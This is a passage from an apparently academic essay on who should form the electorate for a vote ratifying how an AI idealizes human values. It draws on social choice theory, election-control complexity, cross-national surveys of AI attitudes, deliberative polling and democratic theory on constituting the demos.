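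There is less reason to think that anyone chose the electorate to fix the result. Parliament mostly reused the rules for general elections. The House of Lords voted to add 16- and 17-year-olds, and the Commons refused. The government was campaigning for Remain, so it was excluding people who would probably have helped its side, although many of its MPs wanted to leave.

Other boundaries would have changed the result more clearly. Scotland voted 62 per cent for Remain and Northern Ireland 56 per cent, so both would have stayed if each had decided for itself. In an EU-wide vote, the British, at about an eighth of the population, could not have won on their own even if they had all voted to leave. But hardly anyone thought that Germans and Italians should vote on whether Britain could go. People can usually leave a club without the other members' permission, even when the others will then pay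 higher fees.

The formula can't show whether an excluded group deserves a vote. A German in Munich and a German who had lived in Leeds for twenty years would count the same in the formula if both would have voted Remain, but only the one in Leeds could make Valentini's complaint about broken terms.

### When the electorate makes no difference

The choice of electorate matters least when people broadly agree. Suppose a developer adds a fourth procedure, under which the AI idealizes only the wishes of the company's shareholders. If 95 per cent of people in the developer countries and 90 per cent of everyone else oppose it, the procedure will lose under almost any electorate except one made up only of shareholders. People can agree on this and still disagree fiercely about the other three procedures.

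An exclusion can also leave the result unchanged because it is unrelated to opinion. Suppose only people born on odd-numbered days of the month could vote. Roughly half of humanity would be excluded, so no result would pass the worst-case test. But people born on even-numbered days presumably have much the same views about AI as people born on odd-numbered days. With about four billion people in each group, their levels of support would probably differ by around a thousandth of a percentage point, so even a 51 to 49 result would be the same if everyone voted.

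People born on the 6th would still be entitled to complain. Arrhenius suggests that a person has some influence over a choice between A and B if there is a possible set of opinions under which A wins if and only if she prefers it. Someone born on the 7th has that influence, however unlikely her vote is to be decisive, but someone born on the 6th does not. So evidence that a group's votes would not change the result is a poor reason to deny the group a vote, even if that evidence makes the result easier to trust.

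Real exclusions seldom resemble the birthday rule. Countries, age groups and religions often differ over tradition and authority, and the sample procedures differ in how they treat both. Sometimes two excluded groups lean in opposite directions and cancel out, but organizers can't count on that.

The organizers might avoid choosing between electorates by letting each group vote separately and seeing whether the results agree. With two options this works, because if most people in the developer countries and most people elsewhere prefer light correction, so do most people in the two groups combined. With three or more options, whether the combined group would choose the option both groups chose separately depends on how the organizers count the votes.

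In 1975, the mathematician H. Peyton Young studied voting rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike. He asked which of them guarantee that if two separate electorates choose the same winner, the merged electorate will choose it too. Apart from technicalities about ties, he found that only scoring rules do this. A scoring rule gives each option a fixed number of points for every voter who ranks it first, a fixed number for every voter who ranks it second, and so on. For example, counting only first choices is a scoring rule that gives one point for first place and none for the others.

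Rules based on comparing options two at a time can break such an agreement. Take the same 20 developer-country voters, who choose full extrapolation, and put them together with 40 new people from other countries:

- 16 rank full extrapolation first, then community reflection, then light correction.
- 12 rank community reflection first, then light correction, then full extrapolation.
- 12 rank light correction first, then full extrapolation, then community reflection.

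Among these 40, full extrapolation beats community reflection by 28 to 12, community reflection beats light correction by 28 to 12, and light correction beats full extrapolation by 24 to 16. One common way to settle such a cycle is to choose the option whose worst defeat is the narrowest. Full extrapolation wins under this rule, so both groups have chosen it. But when all 60 people vote together, light correction beats both other options by 32 to 28.

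This happens only when at least one of the groups has no option that beats all the others. If full extrapolation beat both rivals in each group, it would still win when the votes were added together. The organizers could rule out the problem by using a scoring rule, but they would have to choose the rule carefully. Counting only first choices, for example, never breaks an agreement between groups, but when the 100 living people voted in the earlier example, it selected the procedure that 55 of them liked least.

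### Adding and removing voters on purpose

Computer scientists have studied how an organizer could get a particular winner by changing who votes, which they call control. *Anyone but Him* defines the problem for an organizer who knows how every registered and unregistered voter ranks the options and may register up to k more people. The task is to determine whether the organizer can choose those people so that a favoured option wins outright. In a similar problem, the organizer may disenfranchise up to k people. *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting* (2012) compares adding voters to a registration drive and removing voters to voter suppression.

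Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987), in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, began this line of work. They found that some voting rules can be controlled in principle, but working out whom to add or remove would take too much computing. Other rules are easy to control, including the one under which the option with the most first choices wins. Under that rule, an organizer who wants to help community reflection can register people who rank it first until it wins or he reaches his limit.

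Choosing voters to produce a particular winner is much harder when the winner has to beat every rival in a separate comparison. A new voter who helps the favoured option against one rival may hurt it against another, so the organizer has to find a combination of people that works in every comparison. No known method does this quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The original proof that removing voters is also hard in this way assumed that a voter could be indifferent between several options. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) proves the same result without this assumption.

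Someone who only wants to stop an option from winning has an easier task. *Anyone but Him* finds that this kind of control is computationally easy when the option with the most first choices wins, when the winner has to beat every rival, and when voters approve as many options as they like. When options are compared in pairs, the organizer can try to bring one rival to a tie with the unwanted option, then try the next rival if that fails. In the electorate of 100, light correction leads community reflection by 55 to 45, so adding ten supporters of community reflection or removing ten supporters of light correction would produce a tie.

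The difficulty of computing which voters to add would give a ratifying vote very little protection from manipulation. The problem gets hard as the number of options grows, but three procedures can be ranked in only six ways (leaving out ties), so an organizer would just need to decide how many people with each ranking to add. He also could not pick voters one by one without everyone noticing, so he would choose between broad categories such as citizens, adults or everyone alive. With perhaps a dozen such electorates to consider, he might learn from a few opinion polls which procedure each would pick.

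Uncertainty about how people would vote protects against control better than computational difficulty does. The results about control assume that the organizer knows everyone's ranking, but the procedures are unfamiliar, and opinions might change a good deal during a campaign. The uncertainty is greatest before anyone has polled people about the options.

### Deciding who counts before an AI can help

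Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that we cannot leave the whole question to the AI, even if it will be better than we are at predicting opinions and comparing arguments. (He is not the Baum who wrote with Steingrüber.) An AI that acts on society's values needs a rule about whose values count, a way of finding out what those values are, and a way of combining them. Baum calls these standing, measurement and aggregation. The AI could later reconsider all three, but it would have to consult somebody in some way, and its designers would already have decided whom and how. He compares this to women's suffrage in the United States and elsewhere, where the men who already had the vote had to vote to give it to women.

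A ratifying vote requires all three decisions twice, once for the electorate and once for each procedure's extrapolation base.

When no one decides who has standing, it usually goes to whoever happens to be nearby. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its passengers. They want to arrive quickly, so the car learns to drive fast, and everyone else breathes the extra pollution. One study he cites found that a car's programming could change its energy use per mile by 13 per cent, which would be a large amount across the world's traffic. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and they soon taught it to be obscene.

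Baum suspects that leaving out children may do limited harm as long as their parents count, because parents invest so much in them. He is more worried about future generations, since people tend to value distant events less than present ones. In the formula, he expects q to be close to p for children but possibly far from p for future people. He notes one exception for children, which is that young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people, so an AI that enforced standards of public behaviour might be stricter if it learned only from adults.

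Seth Baum concludes that social choice is a weaker basis for an AI's ethics than it first appears, and that builders should more seriously consider choosing an ethical view themselves. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue similarly in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views only moves moral commitments elsewhere, often where they are hard to see. But Seth Baum admits that an ethical view chosen in advance still has to specify who counts. A builder who skipped the vote and programmed an AI to maximize welfare would have to decide, alone, whether to include the welfare of goats and of people not yet born.

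### Steering an AI by changing who counts

Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, asks how someone could exploit these decisions. Designers usually have several defensible rules to choose from, so they could work out which one gives the result they want, adopt it, and defend it entirely on principle. Baum calls this choosing an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason. He notes that American parties' positions on statehood for the District of Columbia coincide with their interests, as their positions on Alaska and Hawaii once did.

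In the invented example with three electorates, an organizer could find a principle to justify whichever electorate favored their preferred result. One who wanted full extrapolation could argue that the voters should be the people bound by the law that enforces the result. One who wanted light correction could appeal to the equality of everyone alive, and one who wanted community reflection could appeal to the interests of future generations. Philosophers have defended all three principles in good faith, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an organizer had chosen a principle before or after seeing the polling.

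Once the rule is fixed, people can still change who satisfies it. In Baum's most extreme case, one country builds a powerful AI system that will follow the values of everyone currently alive, while another invests in weapons. The second country kills everyone in the first, and the AI then follows the killers' values. A rule that counts everyone alive does nothing to discourage this, because the dead no longer count. Baum also worries that an attacker might miscalculate. Countries planned for nuclear war for decades before anyone discovered that it could cause a nuclear winter, which would threaten the attacker as well.

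Baum thinks states would be unlikely to kill on that scale merely to influence an AI, except perhaps a very powerful one. A country strong enough to wipe out its rival could also probably seize or destroy the AI, so it would not need to rely on the AI to treat the survivors fairly. But mass killing can have a similar effect even when influencing an AI was never the aim. Baum points out that Indigenous peoples would be a much larger share of the world's population today if they had not suffered genocide. He says they tend to place more value on non-human life and future generations, so a count of everyone now alive gives those values less weight than they might have had. In his view, simply using the present numbers means accepting that "might makes right".

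No other list of voters would correct this. The organizers could give the surviving peoples extra votes, but they would have to guess how many people would have lived without the killing, and disease would have killed many even if the Europeans had meant no harm. They would also have to decide which other massacres to count. Still, the example undermines the idea that one vote per living person is a neutral starting point.

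Other ways of changing the electorate are less drastic. Baum's examples include telling opponents the wrong polling day, refusing workers time off to vote, and the violence that white Americans, including the Ku Klux Klan, used to keep black Americans from voting. Governments have also changed who is born, for example by forcibly sterilizing members of some groups, but that works too slowly to affect a vote in the near future. Copying AI systems that had votes would be much quicker, and an attacker who found a way to change one copy's values might be able to change every copy's.

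In the hypothetical timetable, where people vote in year 0 and the AI measures their values in year 2, someone could manipulate the vote and the extrapolation base separately. A government that had lost the vote would still have two years to change the extrapolation base. It could expel people to places where the AI had little information about them, or put children through schools designed to change what they wanted. A procedure that used people's values from before the vote would be harder to influence in this way, but it would have to reconstruct the views of people who had since died or changed their minds.

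Baum deliberately defines manipulation broadly, as any action that alters society's combined values in a way that suits the person doing it. Campaigning for women's suffrage and teaching ethics both qualify. He wants a standard for separating good manipulation from bad, but it can't come from society's combined values because the standard partly determines what those values are. One test he suggests is whether an action gives the process a better rule about whose values count, and by that test the suffrage campaign was good manipulation.

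Some campaigners for women's suffrage expected women to vote for restrictions on alcohol. This made the campaigners interested parties, but it did not weaken women's claim to the vote. Similarly, if an organizer gave Ghanaians a vote only because he had seen a poll in which they favoured light correction, people would be right to distrust him, but the Ghanaians would have as good a claim to a vote as before.

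## How far the candidate electorates disagree

Researchers have asked people in many countries how AI should behave, whether they welcome it and who should regulate it. The answers give some idea of how much the electorates disagree. They cannot show how the people left out of a narrow electorate would have voted, because researchers did not ask anyone in the surveys described below to choose between ways of idealizing values.

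### Developer countries and the rest of the world

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey company Dynata recruited them through online panels, using quotas for age, gender and education. Each person chose one proposal for regulating AI from each of nine pairs. A proposal could aim at safety or innovation, put governments or technology firms in charge, and apply nationally or internationally.

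On average, people chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often if it aimed at safety, and about 3 points more often if it was international. These figures understate how people would split in a direct vote, because the two proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43 per cent of the time and applied at the same level equally often. When the proposals differed in aim, the one aimed at safety must have won roughly 60 per cent of the time, and when they differed in level, the international one must have won roughly 53 per cent of the time.

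Respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this to trade and environmental politics, where opinion also tends to follow a country's competitive position. The question was about regulation, not who should vote, but the answers suggest that people in the developer countries are less willing than others to share control of AI.

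On other questions, the two developer countries differ more from each other than from the rest of the world. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39 per cent of Americans. Indonesians were close to the Chinese, at 80 per cent, and the Dutch were close to the Americans, at 36 per cent. If the United States and China voted together, with each person's vote counting equally, about 75 per cent would take the favourable view, which is close to the Chinese figure but almost twice the American one.

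These opinions also change quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses Ipsos data from 30 countries to show that optimism about AI rose in many of them between 2022 and 2025, but by different amounts. A survey taken when organizers drew up the voter roll might be out of date by the time of the vote.

For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed nationally representative samples in 25 countries, not including China. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. The median share across the countries who trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively was 53 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. So even people who agreed with American voters about AI might object to letting those voters decide.

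All these surveys have trouble reaching some of the people whom a narrow electorate would exclude. Online panels miss people without internet access. In India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, Lundgren and Tallberg had so few respondents with little education that some of those respondents' answers counted more than 16 times as much as an average respondent's. UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) is one of the broadest, with 36 languages and 21 countries, but those countries represent only 63 per cent of the world's population. Respondents in China may also hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes.

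### AI developers and the public

AI companies have also compared their own rules with what the public wants, which gives some evidence about how far a project's contributors might differ from everyone else. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which opinions were likely to differ. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave.

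The participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But the model had already learned from data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect its training rather than the rules. The average is also weak evidence about particular countries, and all participants had to be able to read English. OpenAI decided which of the participants' suggestions to adopt, and it did not ask them whether its proposed changes matched what they had meant.

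In Anthropic's earlier *Collective Constitutional AI* project, the principles that about 1,000 Americans settled on shared only about half their ideas with the company's list. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The participants agreed on most statements, although an analysis of their votes found two distinct opinion groups. OpenAI's study extended this kind of exercise beyond the United States, but it asked people to rank answers rather than write principles, so its 80 per cent figure is not comparable with the overlap of about half in Anthropic's project.

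The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* draws on a wider range of countries. This research organization has held seven rounds of Global Dialogues with more than 6,000 people across 70 countries. It uses an AI-assisted interface to ask them how they use AI, how much they trust it and how it affects their lives, and to collect their reasons. In one round, it surveyed 1,000 people from around 70 countries and described them as a stratified representative sample, meaning one drawn from each of several groups in the population. In an eighth round, described in its *Built on Shared Knowledge*, it asked 1,041 people in 64 countries what economic future they want from AI.

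A round of this size is useful for comparing continents but not countries. With 1,000 people spread evenly over 70 countries, each country would have about 14 respondents and a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. Combining all seven rounds would reduce that to about 11 points, but only for questions that appeared in every round.

### Disagreement within countries

The national averages don't show how much people in the same country disagree. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people on a scale from 1 to 7 whether AI requires regulation. The national averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. That difference of 0.8 is about half the standard deviation among all respondents, 1.63.

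Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found something similar when they studied people's values by asking which chatbot answers they preferred. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people to represent the populations of Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose between four answers to each. The researchers selected some of these answers to express opposing values, such as traditional religious belief versus secular reasoning, or economic and physical security versus self-expression. For example, someone grieving might be told to draw strength from faith, or told simply that healing takes time.

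In all five countries, people's choices averaged near the middle, but many people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. A religious American might therefore have more in common with a religious Indian than with a secular neighbour. If that also holds for views about idealizing values, the people excluded from the vote would not have voted as a bloc, and many of them would share their views with some voters in the developer countries.

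Earlier studies put more emphasis on national differences. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) collected almost 40 million decisions from website visitors about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The countries fell into three broad clusters, labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving young people over old ones, for example, was weaker in the Eastern cluster. But the clusters differed mainly in how strongly people held preferences that were common everywhere. The visitors had also chosen to take part, so they were unusually young, male and educated. A later study of 70,000 people in 42 countries (Awad et al., 2020) used three versions of the trolley problem, in which killing one person saves several others. People in every country ranked the three sacrifices in the same order of acceptability, though the share who accepted each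 one varied.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed statements by 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers about how an AI should behave. Each person had written a few sentences in their own words for an earlier research project called PRISM. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached a quarter. Latin Americans were 13 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to ask for truthfulness, and people from Germanic Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for caution and careful thought. Some differences within countries were almost as large. Men were about 12 points less likely than women to ask for a friendly, caring AI, and people with a graduate degree were 11 points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness.

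The regional figures are tentative, because Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for patterns without predicting any beforehand, and the sample has few people from the Global South. The crowdworkers also wrote down what came to mind first, so someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

### How much an AI learns from the choice of people

Differences of opinion matter for the extrapolation base as well as the electorate, because a procedure's result may depend on whose values the AI learns. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small scale in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 Americans and Germans through the online platform Prolific and asked each to rate five AI answers to prompts about gender. They then trained separate versions of seven AI models on ratings from different groups.

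Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on white people's ratings instead of black people's made a similar difference. Models trained on women's ratings wrote answers that were about 3 points less toxic than those from models trained on men's ratings. The researchers did not train separate models for different countries or ages. People aged 51 to 60 found the answers less helpful than younger people did, but age had no consistent effect on the two qualities used in training.

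How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Keeping every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 8 points more than using only the majority's rating for each answer. This supports Seth Baum's view that designers have to justify how they measure and combine people's values as well as whose values they include. The evidence is limited, though, because another AI model scored the answers, and teaching a chatbot to write more politely falls far short of getting it to work out what humanity would want on reflection.

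The default answers of current AI models would be a poor guide to how excluded people would vote, because the models seem worst at representing some of the people who would have the most trouble getting a vote. When Zhang and colleagues gave their prompts to 21 leading models in English, nearly all the answers favoured secular reasoning and self-expression, which matched only 41 per cent of people's preference scores. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models' stated values with responses to the European Social Survey and finds that the models are closer to highly educated people and further from religious people and those with a non-Western migration background.

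Models can express other values when someone asks them to. When models answered in the usual way, on average only 15 per cent of their sets of four answers included a traditional one. When Zhang and colleagues asked for four answers that represented diverse values, 60 per cent did. So an AI might help organizers draft a wider range of options, but its answers would not show how many people wanted each one.

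### Children and future generations

Polls provide little evidence of what young children would want. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulating AI increases with age, but they surveyed only adults, and a difference between people of 25 and 65 is weak evidence of a six-year-old's preferences. For people not yet born, the nearest evidence is how much values have changed between past generations.

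The political scientist Ronald Inglehart asked western Europeans in 1970 which goals their country should put first. Those who gave priority to order and stable prices outnumbered those who chose free speech and more say in government by about four to one. By 2006 the two groups were about equal. Much of the change came from younger people, who had grown up in more secure conditions, replacing older ones.

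Some changes have been much larger. In 1958, 4 per cent of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people, and in 2021, 94 per cent did. Few differences between countries today are that wide. But American opinion about abortion has changed far less over the past fifty years, so a trustee for future people couldn't assume that every present opinion will be overturned.

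She couldn't be sure of the direction of change either. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) examined World Values Survey data from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. It found that values had grown further apart, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, and most of all on tolerance and self-expression. A forecast of Chloe's values based on trends in Sweden would differ from one based on trends in Pakistan.

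Suppose a procedure wins 60 per cent of the votes of everyone alive, and the organizers also want to count the people who will be born in the next seventy years, who make up about half of the combined total. The result would change if fewer than 40 per cent of those future people supported the procedure. Past changes in values show that a difference of more than 20 points can develop over seventy years. But those changes came from peace, schooling, television and many other influences, and not from an AI instructed how to idealize values, so they are weak evidence even about the size of a future change.

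### From opinions about AI to votes on a procedure

People with different values may vote for the same procedure. An evangelical Christian and an atheist could both choose full extrapolation because each expects to be proved right once everyone has heard all the arguments. Two people with the same religion could vote differently because one trusts an AI to reason from their scripture and the other does not. Trust in AI may therefore predict votes on the procedure better than values do.

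It would be hard to infer from the crowdworkers' opinions how they would vote. Almost half asked for truthfulness, and all three procedures would correct factual mistakes. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side presented so that they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. Even light correction, which looks like the least controversial procedure, could therefore divide them over what counts as a mistake. Another 18 per cent objected to an AI that pushes opinions or influences its users. They might therefore reject full extrapolation, or any AI that acts on a corrected version of their wishes.

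*Beyond Preferences* (2026) came closer to the ratifying vote by having people judge two constitutions, or lists of principles for an AI, each written by a different kind of algorithm. The researchers asked 51 people from Prolific which list they would prefer for themselves and which for governing AI across the US population. Asking both questions is useful because someone might want light correction for herself and full extrapolation for her neighbours. But the participants compared finished lists, whereas voters in a ratifying vote would have to choose before anyone knew the result. A sample of 51 also has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

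There is no direct measurement of this disagreement, so the table uses gaps from the surveys. The last column shows how much support a procedure would need in the developer countries to keep its majority if everyone in the world voted. This assumes that support is lower in other countries by the size of the survey gap, and that the developer countries have a fifth of the world's people.

| Gap borrowed from | Size in points | Support needed |
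|---|---|---|
| Latin Americans and the comparison group, on asking for truthfulness | 13 | More than 60% |
| Americans and South Koreans, on being more concerned than excited about AI | 34 | More than 77% |
| Chinese people and Americans, on whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks | 44 | More than 85% |

The third gap is between the two developer countries, so it shows only how far apart two countries can be. The real gap on procedures could be smaller than any of these, or could be in the opposite direction.

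Weighting votes by stakes would require even more information, because the organizers would need to know how much people cared. In a follow-up to its 2025 study, OpenAI asked people to rate criteria for a good answer from -10 to 10, where the sign showed whether the AI should do or avoid something and the size showed how much they cared. But people in different countries may use such scales differently. In a survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which the researchers attributed to survey-answering habits rather than stronger support. Using such ratings as weights without adjustment would give Chinese voters extra influence even if they cared no more than others.

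### Whether discussion would bring people together

Hardly any voters have thought about how an AI should idealize values, so their opinions might shift a lot once they discussed it. The best evidence comes from Deliberative Polls, in which people answer the same questions before and after talking in mixed groups. In 2019, 523 American registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas at one such event, called America in One Room. The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return to their home countries fell from 79 to 40 per cent, and Democrats' support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. The two parties moved closer on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply.

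A 2007 Deliberative Poll in Omagh, Northern Ireland, brought Catholic and Protestant parents together to discuss local schools. Afterwards, people in each community were more likely to see the other as trustworthy and open to reason. Such trust could be valuable in a ratifying vote even if nobody changed sides, because the losers might find it easier to accept the result.

Discussion can also push groups further apart. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) recruited about 60 people from two cities in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. They discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups, each with people from only one city. The Boulder groups became more liberal and most of the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, so the participants from the two cities ended up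 further apart. People within each group also came to agree more with one another.

The groups in Colorado had no trained moderators or balanced briefings, which may explain part of the difference from Dallas. But the results suggest that how much two electorates disagree depends partly on whether they talk to each other. If Americans debated the menu only among themselves, they might agree more with each other and less with everyone else. A mixed assembly might reduce the disagreement between Americans and Ghanaians. The organizers would therefore influence how much the electorates disagree by deciding who takes part in the discussion.

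In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) found that discussion in Deliberative Polls did most to align people's rankings along a common dimension when the issue was unfamiliar. That is encouraging for a vote on unfamiliar procedures, but the effect might be weaker once campaigners had connected those procedures to familiar issues such as religion and family.

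The people in Dallas changed their minds because they spent several days listening to each other, and a control group who stayed at home changed much less. If a global assembly reached agreement in the same way, its members would no longer be typical of the billions who had not attended. OpenAI's participants had less chance to change their minds, since they judged each answer without weighing one principle against another. The company lists more time for deliberation among the improvements it needs.

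## Who decides who votes, and rules that lean less on the answer

Even with a perfect survey of how the candidate electorates disagree, the organizers would not know which electorate should vote. If they put that question to a vote, they would first have to decide who could take part, and holding an earlier vote to decide that would raise the same problem. In a passage that Arrhenius quotes, Frederick Whelan calls this "a regression from which no procedural escape is possible".

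The regress may not stop when a vote includes everyone. Arrhenius thought in 2004 that it would, but he withdrew the claim in a later article because each step back may not bring in more people. Suppose Americans and Chinese people choose the electorate. One person might say everyone alive should have made that choice, and another might say only Americans should have, because American firms are ahead in AI. Even if everyone alive takes part, critics can ask who decided to leave out proxies for people not yet born.

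Arrhenius has a better reply. He argues that who is affected is a question for theory and evidence, and that a majority can get it wrong. An accident at Barsebäck would have endangered Danes however Swedes voted. He adds that if only a democratic decision could justify adopting a principle, nobody could have been justified in bringing democracy to an undemocratic country.

### Three versions of the problem

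Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) argue in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos* that theorists have conflated three problems, and that each has a solution.

The procedural problem is Whelan's regress. If a decision is democratic only when an earlier democratic decision set its rules, then that earlier decision needs another before it, and so on without end. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson reject this condition. If a monarch's last decree before losing power gives everyone a fair and equal chance to argue their case, and the people then vote unanimously for a proposal, their decision is democratic even though nobody voted on the decree, and even if they would have rejected it. Likewise, a king's orders are still monarchical if the people once voted to have a king. Since every country has an undemocratic past, the condition would also mean that nobody has ever made a democratic decision.

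A ratifying vote could therefore be democratic even if a few officials drew up the list of voters. But the monarch in the example let everyone take part. If he had given the vote only to his cousins, they too could have debated freely and agreed unanimously. An electorate does not have to be chosen democratically, but the organizers still need a reason to choose one electorate over another.

The conceptual problem is whether the meaning of "democracy" tells us who the people are. Dahl thought it must at least rule out some answers. If the members of the Soviet Politburo had voted democratically among themselves while ruling everyone else, the Soviet Union would have been a democracy on Joseph Schumpeter's definition, which leaves open who the people are. Goodin goes further and treats the all-affected principle as part of the concept. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson doubt this. Brighouse and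 Fleurbaey, for example, want people with more at stake to have more power, and they don't seem to have misunderstood the word. On this view, the concept can leave the question open as long as something else answers it.

The reason for valuing democracy determines who should vote, which also solves the third problem, the one Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson call value-focused. If democracy is good because it gives people influence over what affects them, the affected people should vote. The philosopher Niko Kolodny values democracy as part of a society in which people relate to one another as equals. On his view, people who have social relations with each other should decide together, and it would not matter if Martians who never dealt with us had no vote. Someone who values democracy because it regularly replaces the people in power, as Schumpeter's work suggests, would want whichever electorate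 keeps that happening.

In a ratifying vote, these reasons lead to different electorates. The first might include Noor, who is born in year 200, if the choice of procedure can affect her. Kolodny's reason arguably excludes her, because she and the voters of year 0 can never deal with each other. The third gives little guidance on a single vote that removes nobody from office. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson accept that different theorists will reach different solutions. So each theory of democracy can provide an answer, but people who hold different theories may still be unable to agree on an electorate.

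Abizadeh (2008) argues in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* that if democratic theory can't justify the boundary of any particular people, as the regress suggests, it was a mistake to assume that the people must have one. He holds that a state has to justify its use of force to everyone it coerces, including foreigners at its borders, by letting them take part in the decision. Coercion needs this justification even when it leaves people plenty of good options, because it subjects them to someone else's will. Borders could still exist on this view. Ontario and Manitoba, for example, have an open border that they control jointly through Canada's federal institutions.

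For the ratifying vote, this shifts the burden of justification to anyone who wants to leave people out. The organizers would have to give Kezia, who wants to travel against her community's code, a say in whether her country votes. But they would still have to decide whom the AI coerces. It coerces Kezia if it refuses to sell her a bus ticket, but theorists could argue for years about whether it coerces her if it only advises the bus company.

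### When theorists disagree about who counts

A majority can't make it true that someone is affected, but the organizers have to act on somebody's judgement. Suppose they consult nine theorists, of whom five would let everyone alive vote and four would also add proxies for future people. Adding two theorists who want proxies would reverse that result, so whoever chose the theorists would in effect choose the electorate. The organizers would therefore face the same regress in deciding whom to consult.

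The organizers could wait for better data before deciding who votes, but firms would go on building AI in the meantime, and the data might not settle the question. Two theorists can agree on everything an AI would do to Noor and still disagree about whether those effects give her a claim to a say. *Who Should Decide?* suggests that most academics, if asked who should choose a new colleague, would fall back on whatever their own department does, but a first worldwide vote has no existing custom to follow.

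Arrhenius recognizes in a footnote that reasonable people will disagree about what counts as being affected, and suggests they might hold one vote on the definition and use the result in every later decision. He thinks everyone should take part, which is impossible in practice but could still be an ideal to approximate, like the imagined agreements in Hobbes and Rawls. The vote would work best if held long before anyone had a particular menu of options in mind. Once people knew that adding proxies would help community reflection, they would take that into account when voting on the definition.

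### Electorates that would keep themselves

Perhaps the organizers could accept an electorate if its members, offered the alternatives, would vote to keep it. In 1959 Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and in 1971 they voted by about two to one in favour. By this test, the all-male electorate was acceptable in 1959 and unacceptable in 1971, but the women who had reason to complain about it could not vote on either occasion.

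The test can accept a narrow electorate and a wide one at the same time. In the invented example, the developer countries choose full extrapolation, everyone alive chooses light correction, and adding the proxies for future people produces community reflection. If voters know this and care only about the result, all three electorates pass. The 20 people in the developer countries prefer their own electorate to everyone alive by 12 to 8, and to the electorate with proxies by 20 to 0. The 100 living people prefer theirs to the developer countries by 68 to 32, and to the electorate with proxies by 55 to 45. With the proxies included, the 250 voters prefer theirs to either alternative by 195 to 55.

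Any electorate, even a board of twelve shareholders, passes this test if one procedure beats every other in a straight vote among its members. They get that procedure by keeping the electorate as it is, and most of them prefer it to any different one that another electorate would choose. The test can reject such an electorate only if its members care about something besides the result, such as fairness, as many Swiss men presumably did by 1971.

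Arrhenius discusses a related puzzle. Your vote affects me, so perhaps I should have a say in how you vote, and others should have a say in how I use that say. He answers that in a vote on how you should vote, the same people would choose among the same outcomes with the same stakes, so repeating it changes nothing. Voting on who votes is similar when people care only about the result. However many such votes a group holds first, it gets the result it would have chosen directly, so the result depends on which group starts.

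An electorate could also grow gradually. *Voting for Voters* (Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, 1998) models a club whose founders vote in new members, who can then vote in others. One vote is enough to admit a candidate, nobody leaves, and members want as much time as possible with their friends and as little as possible with their enemies. In one example, two founders face four candidates. Each founder likes a different candidate and dislikes the other three. If each votes only for the candidate they like, the club ends up with four members, and neither founder can do better by voting differently. But the club could also end up with six members if both founders vote for everyone. Neither founder wants this larger club, but neither can prevent it alone, because the other's vote is enough to admit every candidate.

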